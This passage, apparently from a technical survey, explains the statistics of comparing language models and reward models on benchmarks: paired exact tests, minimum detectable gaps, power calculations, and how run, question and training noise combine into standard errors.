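It remains to show that a lead of the same size never has a smaller p-value when some questions favor B. Adding one question for each side keeps the lead at *k* and adds two coin tosses. These change the lead in tosses by +2 or −2 with probability ¼ each, and otherwise leave it alone. A sequence newly reaches a lead of *k* if it stood at *k* − 2 and rose, and it drops below *k* if it stood at exactly *k* and fell. The probability of a lead of at least *k* therefore changes by

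¼ × [P(lead = *k* − 2) − P(lead = *k*)]

Leads closer to zero are more likely, and *k* − 2 is at least as close to zero as *k*, so offsetting questions never lower the p-value. For a lead of five or fewer, the p-value is therefore at least 0.0625.

Six is enough only when no question favors B. Otherwise the required lead grows:

| Questions only B got right | Questions only A must get right | Lead needed |
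|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |

In the example, B alone was right on four questions, so A would have needed 13 questions of its own instead of nine.

The minimum gap of six questions equals 20 points on one year of AIME, 6 points on a 100-problem test, 3 points on 200 problems and 1.2 points on MATH-500. Readers can compare a published gap with this minimum even without the results for each question. For example, ThinkPRM's beam search lead of about five problems on 100 MATH-500 problems could not pass a two-sided exact test if each problem was scored once.

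The smallest detectable lead is five questions for the mid-p test, since a 5–0 split gives p = 0.031, and four for the asymptotic version, since a 4–0 split gives p = 0.046. On AIME, these are leads of 16.7 and 13.3 points. For a one-sided exact test, which checks only for a lead by A, the minimum is also five, but the test is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results.

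The rule also applies only when each system gives one right-or-wrong answer per question. If the scores are averages over several runs, the sign-flip test still needs at least six questions with a nonzero difference, but each difference can be a fraction. *KACE* (2026), which describes a method for giving a model stored advice on mathematics problems, ran each method three times on 30 AIME problems. Against one baseline, KACE's average was better on six problems and worse on none, so the p-value was 0.031. The gap was only 6.7 points, equivalent to two problems. The paper does not treat this gap as an established effect, partly because its p-value was the smallest of five uncorrected ones.

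### How many questions a comparison needs

The six-question rule gives the smallest gap that could ever be significant. A researcher planning a test also needs to know how large a true gap must be for the test to detect it most of the time. The probability of detecting a true gap of a given size is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%.

Write *V* for the variance of the difference on one question. The standard error of the gap is then √(*V*/*n*), and the result is significant if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

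δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*V*/*n*) = 2.80 × √(*V*/*n*)

and the number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ is

*n* = 7.85 × *V*/δ²

For the two verifiers, *V* is 0.1275. Detecting a true gap of 5 points takes 7.85 × 0.1275/0.05², or about 400 questions. With 100 questions, the exact test would detect such a gap only about one time in five.

The formula also works on real results. Kotawala took three pairs of language models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, used it to calculate the required number of questions, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples.

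Miller gives a more general version that separates two parts of the variance:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>)/δ²

The first bracket is 2.80 for a 5% test with 80% power, as above. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the systems' long-run average scores. The σ² terms are the variances of repeated answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of answers each system gives per question.

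In Miller's first example, repeated answers do not vary and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The derivation of 1/9 contains a slip. Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the systems, which gives ω² = 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 and reduces the number of questions needed to 727. An ω² of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

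The slip matters less than the assumption that a system's answers do not vary from run to run. Miller's second example uses 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, and adds a variance of 1/6 for each system's repeated answers. The minimum detectable difference is then 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten, because averaging removes most of the run noise. (Without intermediate rounding, the figures are 13.3 and 7.6.) With these variances and one answer per question, detecting a 3-point difference would take nearly 3,900 questions, compared with 969 if answers did not vary.

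### The smallest detectable gap on common test sets

When each system answers once, *V* is close to the discordant share *d*, and the minimum detectable difference is about 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*). The table shows this difference in percentage points for 13% discordance, as in the example, and for a lower and a higher rate. A dash means that no possible gap is large enough to detect.

| Questions | Example | Six-question minimum | 5% discordant | 13% discordant | 25% discordant |
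|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One year of AIME | 20.0 | – | – | – |
| 90 | Three years of AIME | 6.7 | – | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| 100 | Sample of MATH-500 | 6.0 | – | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| 200 | LiveCodeBench subset | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| 500 | MATH-500 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | One part of ProcessBench, scored by accuracy | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

A dash marks a case where the formula gives an impossible gap, because two systems cannot differ by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. For 30 questions and 13% discordance, the formula gives 18.4 points, but the gap can be at most 13 points. With about four discordant questions on average, the exact test would reach significance only 19% of the time even if every disagreement favored A. In general, a test needs about eight discordant questions on average to have 80% power to detect even the largest possible gap.

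Some published tables list minimum detectable differences above this limit. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, uses the same formula with a stricter 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.42. For one language, with 26 items and 3% discordance, its table gives a minimum detectable difference of 11.6 points, although two systems that disagree on 3% of items can differ by at most 3 points. The benchmark's conclusion is still sound because it does not rank systems within a single language. On the full 322 items, pairs of its five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on an average of 3.6% of items. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points, below the smallest detectable gap of 3.6 points.

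The discordant questions are in effect the real sample. A power table in *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, illustrates this. With nine discordant pairs, about 91% must favor one side for the exact test to have 80% power. For the same power, the share is 84% with 15 pairs, and a 75–25 split needs about 30 pairs. After this calculation, *Qistas* increased one part of its test from 30 pairs to 50.

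Small gaps are harder to detect when the two systems disagree on more questions, because disagreements that favor each system about equally add noise to the measured gap. In *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents do only what they are authorized to do, each comparison uses 45 paired scenarios. The minimum detectable difference is about 18.5 points when the systems disagree on 10 scenarios and 42.4 points when they disagree on all 45.

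A researcher therefore needs a rough estimate of the discordance rate before running a test. Kotawala gives the counts for 16 closely ranked pairs of language models, with discordance rates from 0.4% to 26%. A pilot run or published results for similar systems are the best guide.

### Wang's rule of thumb

Readers of a published table usually have only the two scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule for this situation, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. When two models have similar accuracy and answer each question once,

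Var(A − B) ≈ Var(A) = *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is A's accuracy. The paired standard error of the gap is thus about the same as the ordinary standard error of a single score. The example fits the rule exactly, since both variances are 0.1275.

Wang explains the pattern by assuming that each question has its own probability *u* that a model of this strength will answer it correctly, and that *u* follows a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution. Most values of *u* are then near 0 or 1, so most questions are either very hard or very easy for models at that level. Two models answer a given question independently, each with probability *u* of being right. The variance of their difference on that question is 2*u*(1 − *u*), which averages *p*(1 − *p*) over the Beta distribution. An unpaired comparison would have a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the rule means that pairing halves the variance. Kotawala's median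 factor of 2.15 is close to this factor of 2.

The half-widths in the previous section's table can therefore serve as rough thresholds for a statistically significant gap. Two systems that score about 80% need to differ by roughly 7.8 points on 100 questions, or 3.5 points on 500. For the test to detect a gap 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap has to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

Wang found that the rule underestimates the variance on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance. The variance there is closer to that of independent answers, which is larger. The rule can also greatly overestimate the variance for closely related systems. In Kotawala's data, two models of the same family score about 70% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, so the rule gives a variance of 0.21. They disagree on only 0.4% of the questions, and the true variance is 0.004. For the HellaSwag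 pair above, the rule gives 0.145 and the data give 0.054. The rule is more accurate for a pair of unrelated models on MMLU-Pro, where it gives 0.23 and the data give 0.26.

The rule may therefore miss a real improvement between two versions of the same verifier. It is a reasonable first check for a reader who has no other data, but it doesn't justify skipping the paired test when researchers have the results for each question.

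### Errors in sample-size calculations

Kotawala describes an easy mistake that leads researchers to plan a test with half the questions it needs. Suppose a researcher expects scores of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between the two systems' results. The correct variance is 0.2275 + 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.327, and the test needs 1,028 questions.

The researcher may instead use a calculator for unpaired proportions and multiply its answer by 1 minus the correlation to account for pairing. Some formulas give 736 questions for these scores, and 736 × 0.7 is 515. That is too few, because 736 reflects the variance of only one score, while a difference between two systems includes the variance of both. With 515 questions, the power would be about 51% instead of 80%.

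Kotawala attributes the figure 736 to Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R package pwr. The Python package statsmodels gives 1,471, which leads to almost the right answer after the multiplication. Conventions can differ between functions and versions, so checking the output is safer than relying on this list. Two systems tested on separate questions would need about 1,470 questions each, and a calculator that gives half of that has left out one of the variances. Kotawala says the tools make this error easy, but does not claim that published evaluations have made it.

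Kotawala also incorrectly calls Miller's sample-size formula unpaired. Miller introduces it with the words "We assume a paired analysis", and its ω² term subtracts twice the covariance between the systems. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² equals Var(A − B), and Miller's formula is the same as Kotawala's. The factor of 2.15 is still a valid measure of how much pairing saves, but it does not measure an improvement over Miller's method.

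Researchers also misuse power calculations by putting the observed gap into the formula after the test and treating the result as new evidence. For a given test, this "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. The gap in a power calculation should be one the researcher would care about, chosen without looking at the results.

### Why significant results from weak tests overstate the gap

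A test with low power usually misses a real difference. When it does find one, the measured gap tends to be larger than the true gap, because only an unusually large measured gap can be significant.

Suppose the true gap between A and B is 5 points, and many research groups each compare them on a different set of 100 questions. With a standard error of 3.6 points, a measured gap must be at least 7 points to be significant in a paired *z* test. By the normal approximation, the significant leads for A therefore average about 9.2 points. If only significant results reach publication, readers will think the gap is nearly twice its true size. With 500 questions, the average significant lead would be about 5.4 points.

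The exaggeration is worse when the true gap is smaller. For a true gap of 2 points at the same discordance, the average significant gap on 100 questions would be about 8.7 points, and about 7% of the significant results would put the worse system ahead. A significant p-value does not protect against either error, because both figures cover only significant results.

Lin's study of video questions gives some evidence that small tests can be unstable. Lin measured four differences between methods on a set of 200 questions and again on the full set of 900. Three were larger on the small set, by up to 3.8 times (6.5 points compared with 1.7), and the fourth changed direction. When Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from the 900, 35.8% of them reversed the direction of the full-set effect. The smallest difference that 200 questions could detect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, while papers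 in that field commonly report gains of 1 to 5 points.

Only part of the shrinkage comes from chance. Lin had used the same 200 questions while developing the system, so some of the early gains may reflect choices that suited those questions. The random subsets do not have this problem, and they show how easily a 200-question test can rank two similar methods in the wrong order.

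## Variation between runs, seeds and machines

Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces run noise but not question noise. Measuring training noise requires training the model again.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model answers a given question correctly with probability *u*, which is high for easy questions and low for hard ones. Let *p* be the average of *u* over all questions of the same kind. One answer to a random question is right with probability *p*, so its score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). This total has two parts:

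- Question noise is the variance of *u* from question to question. It equals E[*u*²] − *p*², where E means the average over questions.
- Run noise is the variance of an answer to a fixed question, *u*(1 − *u*), averaged over questions. It equals *p* − E[*u*²].

Adding the two cancels E[*u*²] and leaves *p* − *p*², so

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*u*) + E[*u*(1 − *u*)]

If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its average score is

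(Var(*u*) + E[*u*(1 − *u*)]/*K*)/*n*

More answers per question shrink the second term toward zero and leave the first untouched. Only more questions reduce both.

If *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on a 30-question test, then *p* is ½, the question noise is 1/12 and the run noise is 1/6, which add up to ¼. With one answer per question, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. With more answers per question, it falls toward a minimum of √(1/360), or 5.3 points.

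A common mistake is to count repeated answers as new questions. With 64 answers to each of the 30 questions, the usual formula treats the 1,920 scores as independent and gives a standard error of √(0.25/1,920), or 1.1 points.

| Answers per question | Correct standard error | If repeats count as new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
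| Unlimited | 5.3 | 0 |

Treating 64 answers to each of 30 questions as independent makes a 95% interval of about ±10.5 points look like ±2.2. The 64 answers to one question all share that question's difficulty, so they carry much less information than answers to 64 different questions. Averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 30 averages, corrects this. The variance of those averages already includes the variation between questions and the variation between answers to the same question, in the right proportion.

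A researcher who can generate at most 1,920 answers and has 1,920 suitable questions should therefore ask each question once. Repeated answers are useful mainly when the number of questions is fixed, as with AIME.

The 5.3-point floor applies to a single score. The gap between two systems often has a much lower floor, because question noise cancels to the extent that the same questions are hard for both. Run noise does not cancel, since each system makes its random choices independently. In the extreme case where both systems have the same *u* on every question, the gap has a standard error of 10.5 points with one answer per question and 1.3 points with 64. Repeated answers can therefore be very useful for comparing two similar systems on AIME, even though they are little help in estimating either system's accuracy on other problems.

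### Why a lower temperature is not a remedy

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, so run noise largely disappears. But Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can turn run noise into question noise and can also change the score itself.

If each of the 30 questions has two possible answers, then at temperature 0 the model always gives the answer it favors, so it is always right where *u* was above ½ and always wrong where *u* was below. Run noise falls from 1/6 to zero, but question noise rises from 1/12 to ¼. The standard error with one answer per question is still 9.1 points, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it. The average score stays at 50% in this example, but it would have jumped from 60% to 100% if *u* had been 0.6 on every question.

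Wang made a similar comparison of run noise and question noise on CRUXEval, a benchmark about what short programs do. Run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both temperatures. Wang's theory fits less well when models write out their reasoning before answering, so the total may behave differently for long mathematical solutions.

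Temperature also has a large effect on accuracy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found that a model's average score could change by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs, so lowering the temperature to get steadier scores may make the model perform worse. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across tests.

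### How much scores change between evaluation seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. Two were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, five were trained from the smaller of these with further reinforcement learning, and two were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 points on AMC'23, but much less on MATH-500.

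The paper's text gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points. This looks too high, because no standard deviation in the paper's main results table, which covers many more models, is above 9.0. The table below shows the values for the same nine models, based on ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for MATH-500. Its last column gives the highest standard deviation that independent answers could produce, 50/√*n* points.

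| Test set | Standard deviation between seeds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 3.2 to 7.7 | 9.1 |
| AMC'23 | 2.7 to 5.7 | 7.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 2.2 |

These runs used settings tuned for each model, so they differ from the 20-seed runs. Still, a standard deviation of 15 points on AIME is well above the limit for any settings. The 15 points are more likely the range from a model's lowest score to its highest. Twenty runs typically span 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

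The smaller values also agree with theory. If *u* follows the Beta distribution that Wang proposes, run noise is half of *p*(1 − *p*). For the nine models on AIME'24, this predicts an average standard deviation of 5.9 points, close to the 5.7 in the results table.

A few entries for other models are harder to explain. On MATH-500, the standard deviation is 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 6.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, both far above the limit of 2.2. Independent randomness on each question is very unlikely to produce such values, even with only three runs, so something that affected many questions at once probably changed between the runs.

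A standard deviation of 5.7 points is large enough to make most single-run comparisons on AIME unreliable. If the same model is run on the test twice, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 8 points, or more than two problems. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published reasoning methods against this spread, many of the gains fell within it.

They found that averages of one or two runs were very unstable and averages of ten much less so, and they recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. The smaller DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. Averaging ten runs reduces this run noise to 1.5 points, but the standard error for AIME-like problems falls only from 8.3 to 6.9 points, because most of it comes from having just 30 questions. Reporting "28.7 ± 1.5" would therefore be correct only for these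 30 problems, and would understate the uncertainty about the model's score on similar ones.

The opposite error is to treat a small spread between runs as the whole uncertainty. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs at temperature 0. It warns against using these to compare two models, because every run used the same questions.

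### Machines, software and settings

A fixed seed does not guarantee the same answers on another machine. Graphics processors can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly. When two words are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the solution may then differ too.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different processors and memory. On AIME'24, the average score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model differed by up to 8 points between clusters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's average differed by up to 6. Results on AMC'23 were similar.

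Run noise explains some of this spread. If each run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the averages of ten runs on five identical clusters would typically span about 4.4 points. Chance would not usually produce a spread of 8 points, but it could plausibly produce one of 6. If hardware only adds random rounding differences, a new machine acts like a new seed, and averaging over more runs reduces the noise. But if one cluster gives systematically lower scores, no number of runs on that cluster alone will show it.

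The evaluation software can also affect scores, since programs differ in how they phrase the prompt and find the final answer in a solution. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, using three seeds. They describe the differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but in their table DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both programs, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. The 4.5-point difference could be chance, because its standard error from run noise is about 2.6 points.

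Other settings have larger effects:

- The top-p setting restricts the model to the likeliest words that together reach a given probability. Changing it moved scores by up to 8 points.
- A low limit on the length of the output cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer.
- Leaving out the chat format that a model saw in training lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions.

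Published results differ in all these respects. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings behind the AIME'24 scores of 21 open models. Where the original papers reported them, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and answers per question from 1 to 64. If a paper compares its new method with a baseline score from another paper that used different settings, the gap contains bias as well as noise. More runs or questions do not reduce this bias, and a confidence interval does not account for it. The only good solution is to run both systems on the same machine with the same software, and to give each its own best settings.

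### Run noise when comparing two systems

Wang measured question noise and run noise for many pairs of models. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error of the gap between two models due to question noise was typically less than half that due to run noise.

Averaging can therefore reduce the standard error substantially. When two models score about 85% on MATH-500 and each answers every question once, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the standard deviation of question noise is half that of run noise, ten answers per question reduce the standard error to about 0.85 points. The smallest significant gap then falls from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

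The effect was stronger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Question noise was about a sixth of run noise, so averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter. In practice, Wang averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which increased the gap between the runs from 1.7 standard errors (not significant) to 3.5 (clearly significant).

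Pairing and averaging work best together. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem from each model. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

To estimate run noise, most researchers repeat the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the final scores. Wang shows that this wastes information. A much better method is to calculate the variance of the answers to each question, average it over the questions and divide by the number of questions, *n*. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the usual estimate was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate. The per-question method does better because it uses the variation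 in the answers to all 100 questions, while the usual method uses only five final scores.

Question noise needs a correction when there are few answers per question. An average of five answers still contains a fifth of the run noise, which makes the questions seem to differ more than they do. The corrected estimate is

question noise = variance of the question averages − (run noise)/*K*

Without this correction, Wang's estimates for pairs of models on MATH-500 had errors of about 70% at five answers per question, even with thousands of simulated questions.

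Averaging over many answers can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose one model is right 61% of the time on every true-or-false question and another is right 60% of the time. With enough answers, the first will score significantly higher, but if users take a majority vote over many answers, both will be right almost every time. Average accuracy may therefore be the wrong measure for a system that will run with voting or best-of-N.

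### Training the same model again

All the experiments above repeat a test on a finished model. A paper that proposes a training method makes a broader claim, about a method that could have produced many different models. A new training seed can change the answers to many questions at once, so a longer test doesn't average out training noise. Wang's better estimate of run noise doesn't work for training noise either, because it assumes that randomness affects each question independently.

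In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared several training recipes and datasets for making open models reason in Greek, and wrote down conclusions about which were better. Late in the project, they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and tested each version on the same 1,000 items at temperature 0. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

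The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation was 4.4 points. They estimated the uncertainty from the choice of 1,000 items at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the corresponding figure for training noise is ±8.6 points.

The low score came mostly from the logic items. The headline figure is the average of the mathematics, common sense and logic scores, and the logic score was 35.6 for the weak version and about 55 for the other two. A fall of 20 points in one of three equal parts lowers the average by nearly 7, which is almost the whole difference. On the logic items, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that changing the seed cut the share of true statements a model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model shifted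 toward answering "unknown". The weak version also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The seed seems to have changed how the model answered more than how well it could reason, and a benchmark score combines both effects.

Three trained models are too few to estimate training noise well, since the 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the standard deviation is about 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power would take 11 trained models for each recipe, and detecting 3.2 points would take 40. The team did not have the resources for either. One finding about recipes, an accuracy difference of 6.9 points, was statistically reliable because it was based on 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

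### Retraining reward models

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained 60 small reward models, covering five training objectives and several kinds of training labels with three seeds each, and tested them on 22,561 pairs of answers. With ordinary labels, the accuracies of the three seeds differed by at most 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the objective. For the standard objective, they were 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6%. Question noise gives a standard error of about 0.3 points on a test of this size, so seed noise and question noise were similar in size.

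However, the stability of accuracy was a poor guide to the stability of other measures. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the scores changed when an answer was edited, for instance to make it longer or more positive. They compared two ways of assigning the same labels to the training pairs, and for three of the five objectives, which one gave the larger change depended on the seed. In the Greek study, accuracy was unstable but the language and length of the reasoning were stable.

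Small parts of a benchmark can be much less stable than the whole. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six parts. One part, Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to collect preference data cheaply, retrained a reward model with five seeds and reported a "variance" of 0.072 on Ties. This is probably a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 7.2 points out of 100. The overall score is the plain average of the six parts, so Ties alone would add about 1.2 points of training noise to it.

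The same study then trained the model five times with one fixed seed, and the figure dropped to 0.008. Most of the variation therefore came from the random choices that the seed controls, and little came from rounding differences between the machines' calculations.

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models themselves, but their table gives only the best result across seeds and training settings for each combination of base model and data. It therefore doesn't show how much the results varied between seeds.

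Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured variation in scores rather than in accuracy. They trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and ran them on the original RewardBench, which has pairs of better and worse answers. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for the better answer in a pair typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

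Much of this disagreement is harmless, because a model that scores every answer 2 points higher still ranks them in the same order. The gap between the scores of the better and worse answers is a fairer measure of disagreement. Its variance averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but only 0.09 on reasoning questions. Even a large variance doesn't prove that the models preferred different answers, because a standard deviation of 1.5 points will almost never reverse an average gap of 6.

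Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) explain in a companion paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, that they trained only the final scoring layers of these ten models, on top of one shared, fixed network. The figures may therefore understate the variation from retraining a whole reward model.

### How large training noise usually is

Studies of other kinds of models have also repeated training. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three methods for answering questions with a search engine, using five seeds each. *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning of an agent for machine learning tasks, and *PRISM* (2026) retrained a model that designs teams of agents. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, includes two models trained on the same preference data with the same method (KTO) but different seeds.

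| Study | Seeds | Test | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 3 | 22,561 answer pairs | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| *PRISM* | 3 | Six benchmarks, separately | Mostly below 0.6, at most 1.9 |
| *MLToolBench* | 3 | Machine learning tasks | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | Average of several benchmarks | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| *CaveBench* | 2 | All questions | 1.8 |
| *CaveBench* | 2 | 200 questions of one length | 4.6 |
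| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | 1,000 Greek items | 4.4 |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 5 | Ties, 102 questions | Probably 7.2 |

The values range from a tenth of a point to about 7 points, so no single figure can replace a measurement. They tend to be larger on small tests and single parts of a benchmark, where one change in behavior affects a large share of the questions. On the 200 CaveBench questions, the two seeds scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers, while their overall scores were closer, at 47.8% and 50.3%. Some of the variation may also be run noise, because models that answer with some randomness would score slightly differently even if retraining had produced identical copies.

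The small standard deviations may be underestimates. With three seeds, the true standard deviation can plausibly be six times the measured one, so a measured 0.6 points is compatible with a true value of almost 4. With five seeds, the factor is about three. None of these studies retrained a process reward model, so they are only a rough guide to the training noise in a result like ThinkPRM's.

A few seeds can be enough when the difference between methods is large compared with the noise. Over five seeds, SD-Search averaged 42.8% and one of its baselines averaged 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The gap is 4.7 standard errors, and a *t*-test on the ten scores gives a p-value of about 0.0015. Five seeds cannot distinguish SD-Search from the other baseline, which averaged 42.9%. Both comparisons account only for training noise on a fixed set of questions, so a claim about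 other questions would also have to include question noise.

### Which noise matters for which claim

The right standard error depends on what a researcher wants to conclude.

| Claim | Noise to include |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint does better on these particular questions | Run noise |
| This checkpoint does better on questions of this kind | Run noise and question noise |
| This training method is better | Run noise, question noise and training noise |

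The first claim is rarely the interesting one, though Wang mentions exceptions, namely important open problems and driving tests with a published list of questions. A company choosing between two finished verifiers needs the second claim, and it can ignore training noise because it will use exactly the models it tested. Most research papers make the third claim.

A paired test on two checkpoints supports only the second claim. Wang showed this by applying the test to pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If training noise had no effect, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, more pairs did so than expected. The test correctly identified one checkpoint in each of these pairs as better, but both came from the same method. On HellaSwag, fewer pairs than expected differed significantly.

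In a more extreme example, *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, three times with each of two rewards, and measured how much their behavior depended on their stated reasoning. The effect was statistically significant in every run, but with a reward for accuracy it was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the three seeds. A paper based on one run could therefore have reported a significant effect in either direction.

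Training noise can be added to the standard error in a simple way. Suppose a method produces *M* trained models, whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ. If a new seed raises or lowers *u* equally on all questions, the variance of the method's average score is

Var(*u*)/*n* + E[*u*(1 − *u*)]/(*nKM*) + τ²/*M*

The last term doesn't contain *n* or *K*, so only training more models reduces it.

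In the previous section's example, two verifiers differed by 5 points on 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.6 points and a p-value of 0.0026. If each method has produced only one verifier, and retraining would change its accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for the difference between the methods is √(1.6² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.2 points. The gap is then about 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.12. The result is still strong evidence that one checkpoint is better, but only weak evidence that its method is better.

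Testing on more questions would not solve this, because the standard error cannot fall below 2.8 points with one trained model per method. With three models per method, it would be at most 2.3 points on the same 500 questions. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using its checkpoint, because a reward model works best when it shares its origins with the model it helps to train. Developers who follow this advice will train with a new seed, so they can expect the recipe's average performance rather than the score of the best checkpoint in the table.

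## Scores built from subsets, shared candidates and model-made labels

The formulas so far apply to scores that are plain averages over unrelated questions with correct labels. Few published scores for reward models and verifiers are that simple. Some average over categories of very different sizes, some combine two accuracies into an F1, and some depend on which candidates a generator produced. Several items may also come from one prompt, and a language model may have produced the labels.

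### Averages over categories

Malik and colleagues score each of the six parts of RewardBench 2 separately and average the six results without weights. The parts contain different prompts, so their variances add. For an average over *G* parts,

standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE<sub>*G*</sub>²) / *G*

The table applies this to the highest-scoring model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 84.1%.

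| Part | Prompts | Score | Standard error | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 | 6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 3.7 | 33% |
| Math | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 | 23% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 | 35% |

The standard error of the average is 1.1 points. Putting 84.1% and all 1,865 prompts into the simple formula would give 0.85. (The Ties value is an upper estimate, because that part also gives credit for the margins between scores.)

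Ties has 5% of the prompts but accounts for 35% of the variance. One Ties prompt moves the overall score by 0.16 points, compared with 0.03 for one Focus prompt. Doubling Focus would therefore leave the standard error at about 1.08 points. Doubling Ties would lower it to 0.98 and require only 102 new prompts.

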